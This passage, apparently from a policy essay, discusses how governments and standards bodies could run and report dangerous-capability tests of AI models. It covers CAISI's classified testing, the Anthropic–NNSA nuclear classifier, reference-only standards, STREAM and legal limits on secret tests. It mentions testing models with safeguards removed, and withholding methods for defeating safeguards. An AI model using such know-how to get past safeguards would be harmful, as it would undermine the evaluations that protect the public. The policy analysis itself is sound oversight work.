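Secret requirements can also hide slow progress. The TSA tightened its requirements for baggage scanners in 2005 and again in 2010, yet congressional auditors found in 2011 that some machines still operated under the 1998 requirements. Passengers had no way to tell which machines these were. If a developer announced that its model had passed a classified test, the public would need to know at least the test's version and date.

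### CAISI's classified testing

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five participating companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had agreements. Those earlier agreements date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

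Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which works on AI and national security. This arrangement should let agencies with weapons expertise contribute their own questions without giving them to the developer.

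Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. Edwards and The Decoder say only that the agreements support or allow such testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Neither report breaks this total down by subject or says how many evaluations used classified material. CAISI gave the figure when it announced the new agreements, so the evaluations were presumably done under earlier arrangements.

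Testing in a classified facility protects both the questions and the grading of the answers. If a nuclear weapons expert typed a realistic question into a commercial chatbot, the company's logs might contain a secret. Grading can also create sensitive information, because a model's description of a weapon component is unverified until an expert marks it correct. The graded transcript may therefore be more sensitive than anything the developer gave the government.

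CAISI now produces both public guidance on testing and results from classified tests, but it hasn't combined them into a standard. Developers can follow its draft guidance on benchmarks without submitting a model for any classified test, so the guidance isn't a public text with a classified supplement. The testing agreements are also voluntary. A future standard could require developers to submit certain models to an authorised government laboratory and could include public rules for access, reporting and retesting.

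### From nuclear secrets to a list of warning signs

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, shows how a company can use classified expertise without receiving all of it. In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet for purposes such as weapons development, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

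After a year of these tests, the two organisations started to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear topics as concerning or harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it. The NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

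Artificial prompts let the NNSA keep its secrets and Anthropic protect its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, since missing 5.2% of them would produce the overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 4%. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

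Anthropic reports that the classifier raised some false alarms in use. It flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, which another system identified as harmless after reviewing several conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because the staff hadn't written the prompts to suit the NNSA's list. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were or what share the classifier missed.

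The project produced a safeguard, not a capability evaluation. The classifier detects when someone may be asking about a weapon, but it doesn't measure whether Claude can answer correctly and usefully. Indicators of suspicious conversations are much easier to share than an answer key, because an expert can say that a question is worrying without revealing the answer. Agencies could prepare similar lists of indicators for other weapons, but they would find it harder to write an unclassified rubric that still separated correct answers from convincing but wrong ones.

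### What a developer learns from a failed test

Neither Edwards nor The Decoder reports what CAISI must tell a developer whose model does badly in a classified test. Anthropic describes the indicators and example prompts it received, but doesn't say whether the NNSA told it which of Claude's answers were dangerous. A developer can't fix a problem it isn't allowed to know about, so a standard with a classified supplement would have to settle what developers will be told before testing began.

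Telling the developer only "pass" or "fail" would protect the most information, but it invites trial and error. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to fail the test 95% of the time. Its developer makes ten changes that have no effect, and the government retests the model after each one with new questions. If the results are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer might then release the model, sincerely believing that the last change had fixed it.

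A cleared employee of the developer could read the full results, as the security managers of a nuclear plant do. That would help the company judge how serious the failure was and whether to delay release. But the employee couldn't tell uncleared colleagues which answers to remove, and AI companies can't easily move all their training work into classified facilities.

The agency could instead prepare unclassified feedback, as the NNSA did with its indicators. It might name the broad topic, state how much the model exceeded the limit, and supply harmless questions that reveal the same weakness. Even this could disclose something, as any breakdown of results by topic does. The public standard could specify the feedback's format and deadline, while the agency decided what was safe to write in each case. The developer should also be able to appeal to a cleared reviewer outside the testing agency,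 because it would otherwise have no way to challenge a mistake in the answer key.

### When countries write their own supplements

Allies can sometimes share classified information. The United States and Britain, for example, exchange information about nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, so they could probably share a classified AI test on the subject if both governments wanted to. China belongs to the same AI standards committee as they do but could hardly expect access. The committee can't solve this by asking for more vetted readers, as it might with a restricted annex, because each government decides who may see its secrets.

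Countries without access could write supplements of their own, and these might diverge even if everyone followed the same public text. Suppose the text requires 300 expert-checked questions and a score clearly below the human baseline. On one country's test, a model scores 48% and human experts score 60%. On another's, the same model scores 58% and the experts score 55%. The model passes in one country and fails in the other. The questions might differ in difficulty, the experts might differ in skill, or a government might have chosen topics on which its own companies' models looked safe. Neither government could show the other its questions to settle the matter. (Chance adds a further difference, which depends on the number of questions.)

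Agencies within one country may not agree on what to classify either. A 2024 report from the US Department of Homeland Security recommended common guidance for federal agencies on classifying information about AI and weapons, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Without such guidance, one agency might give a developer feedback that another would treat as classified.

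Governments already keep separate supplements for airport security equipment. European countries jointly test scanners against requirements whose details they don't publish, and the United States has its own secret requirements. A manufacturer can have the same machine tested against both. An AI developer would have more reason to refuse testing by several governments, because CAISI's tests often use models with their safeguards removed. Giving such a model to a rival government could help that government develop weapons, which is the risk the test is meant to measure.

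Countries could limit the divergence by running a shared public test alongside their secret ones. Each government would publish a model's score on the yeast questions and say whether its classified test led to the same conclusion. If two governments repeatedly disagreed about models with similar yeast scores, others would know that their supplements differed, but not why. The standard IEC pulse is a precedent, because countries could approve it without revealing their own threat descriptions. A delegate who knew from a classified test that a proposed limit was too lenient could vote against it, but might not be allowed to tell the committee the reason.

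## Standards that name a test without printing it

A committee can use a reference-only standard to require everyone to take the same dangerous test without holding any part of it. This is a public document that requires a test and identifies its version and custodian but prints none of the questions. It needs no annex or classified supplement because the test exists separately, and the custodian may have finished it years before the committee met.

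For the dangerous version of the 300-question test, the requirement would fit on half a page. The names and numbers in this sample are invented:

> (1) The developer shall submit the model for the Laboratory Troubleshooting Test, version 2.1. (2) The Troubleshooting Test Trust holds the test. The Trust, or a laboratory it has approved, shall run it. (3) The tester shall use a version of the model with reduced refusals, give it the tools listed in Annex A, spend two weeks on prompts, and complete five runs. Nobody who trains models shall see the questions or answers. (4) The tester's report shall state the versions of the test and the model, the average score with its 95% interval, the number of refusals, the human baseline, and whether the score is clearly below that baseline. (5) The report shall include a signed statement from an independent reviewer who has read the questions and the record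 of the runs.

The conditions in the third clause are necessary because people can run the same test in very different ways. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct option, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the multiple-answer format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a standard had named the test without its format, OpenAI could have complied with a result that did not show o3's improvement over o1.

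ISO and IEC might object to a secret test, as they would to a secret annex, because their rules require publicly available documents. A committee could reply that developers need only the result of the test, not its text. But the rules also favour requirements that a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body could each check, and only the custodian and its approved laboratories could check a requirement that relies on a secret test.

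### When the custodian changes the test

"Version 2.1" is a dated reference, so only that version applies, even after a newer one appears. If the clause named the test without a version, the reference would be undated and the latest version would apply. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, a committee should use an undated reference only if it can accept all future changes to the cited document. It's hard to see how a committee could agree to that in advance for test questions it has never read.

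If the custodian replaces 100 of the 300 questions, developers working under a dated reference keep using the old ones until the committee amends the standard. Their scores stay comparable, but the questions become outdated and may leak into training data. Under an undated reference, the new questions apply immediately. This keeps the test current, but it lets the custodian change the requirement without a vote, and the same model might pass the old version and fail the new one.

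If the custodian withdraws version 2.1 after a leak, nobody can comply with the dated clause. An undated clause still works if there is a replacement, but not if the custodian closes. The standard should therefore specify how long old results remain valid and what developers must use in the meantime, which could be the harmless yeast version.

Version numbers offer a compromise. *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends numbers with three parts. The first part changes for significant changes to the design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for corrections. A standard could cite "version 2" of the test, so that the custodian could correct and replace questions but would need the committee's approval for a new design.

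Even correcting the answer key can change a result. Suppose the custodian finds 12 wrong answers in the key, and a model that scored 52% had answered all 12 questions correctly. Its score rises to 56% and the top of its 95% interval moves from 58% to almost 62%, so the developer can no longer rule out expert-level troubleshooting. The custodian would also have to re-mark the human scientists, who probably lost points because of the same errors. It can re-mark both the model and the scientists without retesting them if someone kept their full answers, as the network's guide recommends for models.

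### Process and reporting standards

A process standard tells people how to build or run a test. It might require two experts to check every answer, but each developer could still write its own 300 questions. A reporting standard tells developers what to disclose afterwards, such as the number of questions and the qualifications of the people in the human baseline. A reference-only standard makes developers use the same questions, which neither of the other two does. A committee could combine all three, and the sample clause already includes some rules on process and reporting.

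Some process standards specify very little. NIST proposed to write an early draft of a standard on testing AI and hand it to the standards bodies. According to its outline, the draft would help people design an approach that suited their system and purpose. It would avoid prescriptive recommendations on methods because the methods were changing so quickly. A framework like this could apply to almost any AI system, but two laboratories that followed it could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

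### STREAM

STREAM (ChemBio), the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is far more specific. It sorts its 28 criteria into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report on the 300-question test would have to cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
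| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the key, and who or what marked the replies |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
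| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the 40 scientists were, how well they did, and what time, aids and incentives they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, likely progress, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreement |

A single test doesn't have to meet all 28 criteria because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A report gets half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for giving nearly everything the criterion asks for. All the information must be in one document, so a developer that uses a public benchmark loses the points for human scores if its report omits them, even though the benchmark's own paper includes them.

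McCaslin and colleagues say they grade the reporting, not the test. A report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to discover this. A developer that tried one careless prompt and described it exactly could therefore score better than one that worked on prompts for two weeks and summarised them in a vague sentence. For the same reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

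Developers can get full marks without publishing hazardous details. They can show the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation, in the report. They can also black out part of a sample question. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the pathogen and most of the answer are missing, but readers can still see what kind of task it is and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

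STREAM is less strict about methods for getting around a model's safeguards. A footnote lets developers omit these methods if they have shared them with at least one third party, and it doesn't mention any statement from that party. Readers would then know that someone had seen the methods, but not whether that person thought they were any good.

Others have reached similar positions on disclosure. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, wanted companies to give government bodies any methods and results that were too sensitive to publish, so that the government could verify them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default. UK AISI summarises the exceptions in that piece as "selective disclosure", which means withholding weapons-related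 or cyber datasets and insights into how to defeat safeguards. (Laws that require published reports may have their own rules on redaction.)

### How three real reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. OpenAI met only 8 of 22 for another test, a set of long questions on biological risk.

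The companies could have scored much higher by adopting one another's practices. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Sample questions and elicitation details can be hazardous, so Reed and colleagues would have accepted an attestation in place of either. Since no report met those two criteria, none of the three companies can have supplied an adequate attestation for them.

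Missing information could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the six results, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that comparison is too favourable to the model. Still, a model that performs as well as an expert suggests quite different precautions from one that is only known to be better than its predecessor.

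All three scorers had helped to write STREAM. They had two people grade most tests separately, settled differences together and invited the companies to object, but the scores still depend on how they interpreted their own criteria. The reports also came out before STREAM did, so the scores can't show whether the standard has improved anything. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a later scoring or a version of STREAM for another field. McCaslin and colleagues expected extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be fairly easy.

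*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a much broader reporting format, based on a review of 52 papers and 10 interviews. The project built software to apply the format to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and found systematic gaps in what developers report. The average model has fewer than 18 results, and the results cover fewer than 3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Many of the missing pairs would make little sense, such as a chemistry test for a model that only writes code. But if two developers chose different tests, a reporting standard can't make their scores directly comparable, even if both report perfectly.

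### Two guides to running tests

NIST AI 800-2 and the international network's guide are process documents with much advice on records and reporting. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In February 2026 it published a preliminary consensus, which reflected many of CAISI's efforts, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The full guide was out by 24 July, the date of the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It builds openly on NIST's draft, so the two documents are not independent evidence of what good practice is.

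| | NIST AI 800-2 | The network's guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in October 2026 | Draft from January; apparently no final version | Published |
| Intended users | Technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI | Third-party evaluators |
| Main subject | Automated benchmarks | Automated tests that somebody else has already built |
| Results | Covers analysis and reporting | Covers records and uncertainty; excludes interpretation |
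| AI agents, which use tools over many steps | Included | Excluded, although many of the practices apply |
| Tests of safeguards | Focuses on capabilities | Excluded |
| Human uplift studies | Outside its subject | Excluded |

NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, quotes the draft's statement that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness, and urges NIST to treat reliability as a main objective. Reliability is relevant to weapons tests because a model that answers correctly once in five attempts may help an attacker who can recognise the correct answer but mislead one who can't.

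The network's exclusions affect cyberattack tests most. In a cyber range, the model is an agent that chooses its own actions, so the guide refers evaluators to other documents for much of what they need. Leaving out safeguard tests matters less for a capability evaluation, which often uses a model with reduced safeguards. But a regulator checking whether the public could get dangerous help from the released model would need a separate standard.

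Both guides could apply to the 300-question test, but one piece of the network's advice would suit it badly. The network advises evaluators to develop their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, because otherwise they may find prompts that work only on the practice questions. Its guide suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for practice, which would leave 60 to 90 for the final score. At a score of 52%, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 62% with 90 questions, and from 39% to 65% with 60. Neither interval would rule out a capability at the 60% baseline. The guide does say that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. For a reference-only standard, the better solution is for the custodian to issue separate practice questions and keep all 300 for the final score.

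The guide is more helpful on what testers must keep the same. They should score all answers by the same rules, but they may need different prompts to see the best each model can do. The sample clause follows this approach by fixing the scoring rules and the amount of work put into prompts, while leaving their wording to the tester.

### The objection that a weak test would comply

A developer can follow a process standard carefully and still ask the wrong questions, and it can satisfy a reporting standard by accurately describing a bad test. A reference-only standard stops developers from choosing an easy way to pass, but the custodian's test may also be weak. That would be worse than a weak test at one developer, because developers who write their own tests will probably make different mistakes, while a single mistake in a shared test could let every dangerous model on the market pass.

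Good reporting exposes some weaknesses in a test. Suppose the custodian had recruited 40 leading specialists for the human baseline instead of ordinary laboratory scientists, and they averaged 75%. A model that scored 62% would then pass because it was clearly below the baseline, though it would not have passed against the original 60%. Readers could notice this if the report described the specialists. But however good the report, somebody would have to read the questions to find out that most of them concerned steps an attacker can skip.

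Supporters of reference-only standards can reply that the committee is free to choose a competent custodian and print minimum criteria for the test. For example, it could require at least 300 questions, two outside experts to check each answer, a baseline from at least 40 working scientists, and a new version once the best models score above 90%. These criteria would exclude a careless test without helping an attacker, and the committee could replace a custodian that failed to meet them.

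The standard also needs criteria for the custodian's independence, and a committee could borrow the rules SecureBio has published for itself. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results and discloses any money it takes from developers. It withholds some questions from every outside organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared questions. A model that did much better on the shared questions might have trained on them. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

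SecureBio's rules expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio belongs to the forum and helped to write the standard. So far, this custodian reports on its own compliance with rules it helped to set, so a committee would need someone else to check it.

The reply is convincing for faults that a committee can count, such as too few questions or too many wrong answers, but much less so for relevance, where readers still depend on the judgement of people who have seen the test.

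### What an attestation must contain

Outside confirmation has support in industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outside assessors can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. It recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which seems to leave the choice to the developer. A standard would have to specify when an attestation is compulsory and what it must cover.

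Among the model texts that McCaslin and colleagues provide, a fictional developer reports that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods in detail and agreed with its risk rating. The text presents this as minor evidence, and it would make a poor attestation. The developer wrote the sentence, the experts have no names, and readers can't tell which withheld details they saw. A useful statement about the 300-question test might read:

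> We read all 300 questions in version 2.1 and checked a random 60 of the answers against the scientific literature. We found no errors. The questions cover all but one of the main obstacles in the threat model, and we have described the missing one to the custodian. We read the full records of two of the five runs. The prompts were competent, but more work on them might have raised the score by a few points, which would not change the conclusion. We had ten days. The developer paid our costs and had no power to edit this statement.

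The signatories would add their names, qualifications and other interests. The text contains nothing hazardous, but unlike a statement such as "We found the test appropriate", it lets readers calculate how much reassurance it offers. If 14 or more of the 300 answers were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong answer about 96% of the time. A reader who trusts the reviewers to recognise a wrong answer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are wrong.

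The statement should also say which version of the model the reviewers had access to. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that government and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get any others. Such a reviewer can't confirm what the model would do without them. CAISI now often receives models with reduced safeguards, but a small private reviewer may not.

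Developers will want some control over the text, because a reviewer may see trade secrets. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before it publishes a report, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. When it withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes corrections if it finds a mistake or changes its mind. An attestation needs a similar correction process, since a reviewer may learn months after signing that an answer was wrong.

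Finally, readers need to know about the reviewers who refused to sign. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a bad test, and their judgements are independent. A developer that asked five reviewers would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval, and could publish only that approval. A standard can prevent this by having the custodian choose the reviewer, or by requiring the developer to list everyone it asked.

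## Legal limits on secret requirements and on publication

Restricted annexes, classified supplements and tests that a standard names but doesn't print all subject developers to requirements that most people can't read. A court may refuse to enforce such requirements. The committee can't always publish everything, because other laws forbid releasing some information about weapons. No court appears to have ruled on an AI test method. The closest European cases concern tennis racquets, cigarettes and toys, so applying them to capability evaluations requires inference.

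### The secret list of banned objects

In September 2005, Gottfried Heinrich tried to board a plane in Vienna with tennis racquets in his hand luggage. Security staff stopped him under an EU aviation regulation, and when he boarded anyway, they asked him to leave the plane. The regulation's list of banned objects was in a secret annex, so he couldn't have checked it beforehand.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 March 2009. Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) held that the regulation's unpublished annex did not bind individuals. People must be able to find out exactly what the law requires of them, so nobody can enforce a regulation against them before it appears in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The same is true if EU law tells national governments to impose the obligation. According to *Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston* (2008),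 a notice about the earlier advisory opinion in the case, the Court's adviser had wanted it to declare the whole regulation non-existent, but the judges didn't go that far. They left governments' own security duties in place and did not decide whether the publication rule could have exceptions.

The ruling may leave room for secret tests. The parent law required the Commission to keep certain measures secret, including "performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment", and to share them only with people who needed to know. The Commission admitted that a list of banned objects fell outside these categories, so the Court did not need to decide whether equipment tests could lawfully be kept secret. A government laboratory's test of an AI model is more like checking a scanner than searching a passenger. But a manufacturer whose scanner fails mainly loses sales, while a developer whose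 model fails might also be fined.

The Commission also reviewed the secret annex and found that many of its measures didn't need secrecy, according to a later regulation reproduced on Lexploria, a legal database. It kept others secret, such as detailed procedures for searching aircraft, because publishing them could help someone get round them. A standards committee with a restricted annex could face the same complaint if it kept harmless parts of a test secret along with the dangerous ones.

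### Who has to follow a test method they must buy

An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. The Official Journal doesn't print these methods. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, and 14 other applicants argued that the results were too low. Smokers cover part of the filter with their lips and fingers, and the ISO method takes too little account of this. The applicants wanted the Dutch authorities to use a more intense test.

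In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive's reference to ISO standards was valid but did not bind everyone. Manufacturers had to follow the standards because they could obtain the official text through national standards bodies. The standards did not generally bind the public because they were unpublished. If the ISO methods could not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to decide whether the measurements complied with the rest of the directive. A suitable method had to reflect scientific developments or internationally agreed standards and protect health.

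The Dutch district court then sided with the foundation, and the appeal led to a second European ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* holds that individuals who have had access to the official ISO text can't insist on another method just because the text is unpublished. The foundation had seen the standards, so it lost this point. A study by the Dutch public health institute, cited in Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist*, found that more intense testing could put almost all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market over the legal limits.

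The foundation did win a broader right to read the methods. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) says access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and emphasised that it did not affect copyright protection. Standards bodies can therefore still own their texts, but selling a method at an ordinary price no longer provides sufficient access when EU law makes that method compulsory.

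### Access to toy standards

The third dispute was about access to standards, not an attempt to escape a requirement. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. Manufacturers who follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with EU law. The Commission refused the request to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

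In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the court reasoned that the standards belong to EU law because of their legal effects, so the Commission should have recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2024) pointed out that the judgment did not settle whether the standards had to appear in the Official Journal or whether people only had a right to request copies.

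### A restricted annex under the EU AI Act

The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If an annex to a harmonised standard supplied such a protocol, following it would formally be voluntary, because a developer could either follow it and be presumed compliant or prove compliance in some other way.

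But a court may not accept the distinction between voluntary and compulsory standards. The article *Is it really all about the money* traces a series of judgments, beginning in 2012, in which the Court treated harmonised standards as compulsory in practice because manufacturers found it so hard to prove compliance by other means. AI developers seem likely to face the same difficulty, at least if regulators come to expect results from one particular test.

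Here is what the rulings would probably mean for an annex containing the dangerous version of the 300-question test. Every entry is an inference.

| Who is involved | If the standard stays voluntary | If EU law makes the test compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer that has read the annex | Can use the test to gain the presumption of compliance | Has to use it, and can't object that it is unpublished |
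| A developer that the custodian refused | Has to prove compliance without the presumption | Can argue that the annex doesn't bind it, but still has to obey the published law |
| A campaign group without access | Can't check a developer's claim to have passed | Can ask a court to consider results from another sound test |

The last entry would weaken a secret test considerably. Suppose a model scores 52% on the restricted questions, clearly below the experts' 60%, and a campaign group shows that the model beats experts on a different test. Under the reasoning of the 2022 tobacco ruling, a national court might have to consider the group's result because the group couldn't read the official method. If the group had read it, the 2026 ruling suggests that the court should use the official method.

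The word "general" in the 2026 ruling is a bigger obstacle, since a restricted annex isn't available to everyone. A committee could argue that that case was different because nobody can make a weapon from a method for measuring tar, and because the Court was considering price and copyright, not security. The toy case gives this argument some support. The EU's law on access to documents allows a public interest in disclosure to override commercial interests, but not the protection of public security. The Commission could therefore probably refuse to hand over the dangerous questions. However, being allowed to withhold a document doesn't mean being allowed to enforce it, and Heinrich won without anyone having to give him the annex.

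It would be safer to put the whole obligation in the public text and keep only the means of checking it secret. A developer can understand and follow the requirement "Submit the model to an authorised laboratory and provide a version with reduced refusals" without seeing the test. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself in some circumstances, with help from independent experts, in which case the developer doesn't have to run the secret test. A requirement to "obtain a score below 60%" is harder to defend, because a developer could argue that it can't know in advance what it has to do to comply. The regulator could reply that candidates for a professional exam don't see the questions in advance either, provided they know the syllabus, the pass mark and how to appeal. A court might accept that argument for a test with published topics and harmless sample questions,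 but no ruling has settled the matter.

### When a text is "reasonably available" in the United States

US law has a similar principle. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency can't penalise someone for breaking a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but didn't, unless that person had "actual and timely notice" of the rule's terms. This exception resembles the European one for people who have seen a standard.

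Agencies often cite a private standard instead of reprinting it, a practice called incorporation by reference. This counts as publication if the standard is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. A standard can be reasonably available even if people have to pay for it. In 2014, the Office of the Federal Register rejected a petition to require free online access and instead told agencies to explain how people could obtain the material. A standard that costs 159 Swiss francs could therefore qualify in the United States, although EU courts now require free access to compulsory methods.

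The American wording also looks more favourable to a restricted annex. If a rule applied only to half a dozen large developers, and the custodian approved all of them, an agency could argue that the annex was available to the whole class affected. But the Office's rules accept only published material, and an annex under a confidentiality agreement is not published. The people the rule is meant to protect might also claim to belong to the class, which the Office declined to define.

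Incorporation also fixes the edition, so, like a dated reference, the rule would still point to a leaked version after the custodian withdrew it. An agency could avoid this by writing a rule that requires submitting the model for testing but does not incorporate the questions.

Classified rules need not be published, because the Act's national security exemptions cover the publication requirement as well as requests for documents. Nuclear plants already follow protected guidance on the attackers they must be able to stop. Courts have also accepted some secret rules for ordinary citizens. In 2002, John Gilmore, an American activist, refused to show identification at two airports and challenged the unpublished security directive behind the demand. A federal appeals court read the directive in private and ruled against him in 2006. One reason was that airline staff had told him about the policy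 and how to comply, although Heinrich won his case after also learning about the rule at the airport.

These cases suggest that a secret test would be more likely to survive a challenge in an American court, at least if the government told the developer what it had to do. That too is an inference, because federal agencies apparently haven't yet required developers to pass a weapons-related capability evaluation, and so there has been no requirement to challenge.

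### Information that nobody may print

For nuclear weapons, the law may prevent the committee from publishing the test at all. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. The present definition, from the 1954 Act, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the start, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. The definition makes no exception for data that someone works out from public sources.

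The government tested that last point in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* over a planned article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said he had used only public information and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the Act can lawfully stop a private author from publishing. The Act is still in force, and that question remains unsettled.

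The Department of Energy's 1997 rules required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally whether to classify privately generated data. Such decisions should therefore be rare, but a committee would be unwise to rely on that. Its experts might combine declassified facts into a test question that the department considered secret, and more than 35 national bodies would already have the draft. American members could ask the department to review nuclear questions before circulating them, but other delegates might learn something even from a refusal. The committee would do better to keep realistic nuclear questions out of its drafts.

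### Export controls and the exclusion for published information

Export control is the main restriction on circulating unclassified material about chemistry, biology and hacking. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. They can require a licence to send controlled information abroad or to show it to a foreign colleague inside the United States. A rubric explaining how to produce a pathogen on the government's control list might need a licence, though a general question about yeast wouldn't.

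The regulations don't apply to information that is already "published", which includes anything available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Material that anyone can buy qualifies, so a standard on sale is normally free of these controls. A restricted annex doesn't qualify, because its readers promise not to pass it on. Moving a hazardous rubric from the public text to an annex makes the rubric safer but loses the exclusion. The custodian might then need a licence for each foreign laboratory and would have to check the nationality of readers at American ones. EU export rules have a similar exclusion for information in the public domain, which doesn't cover a restricted annex either.

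Drafts are a harder case because they aren't published yet. The American exclusion covers manuscripts that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors or journal editors for publication, but it doesn't mention standards committees. After the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical proposals at meetings that Huawei also attended, and some stayed silent. The Commerce Department responded in 2020 with a special rule for standards work, which it broadened in September 2022 to cover other organisations on its list of restricted foreign parties.

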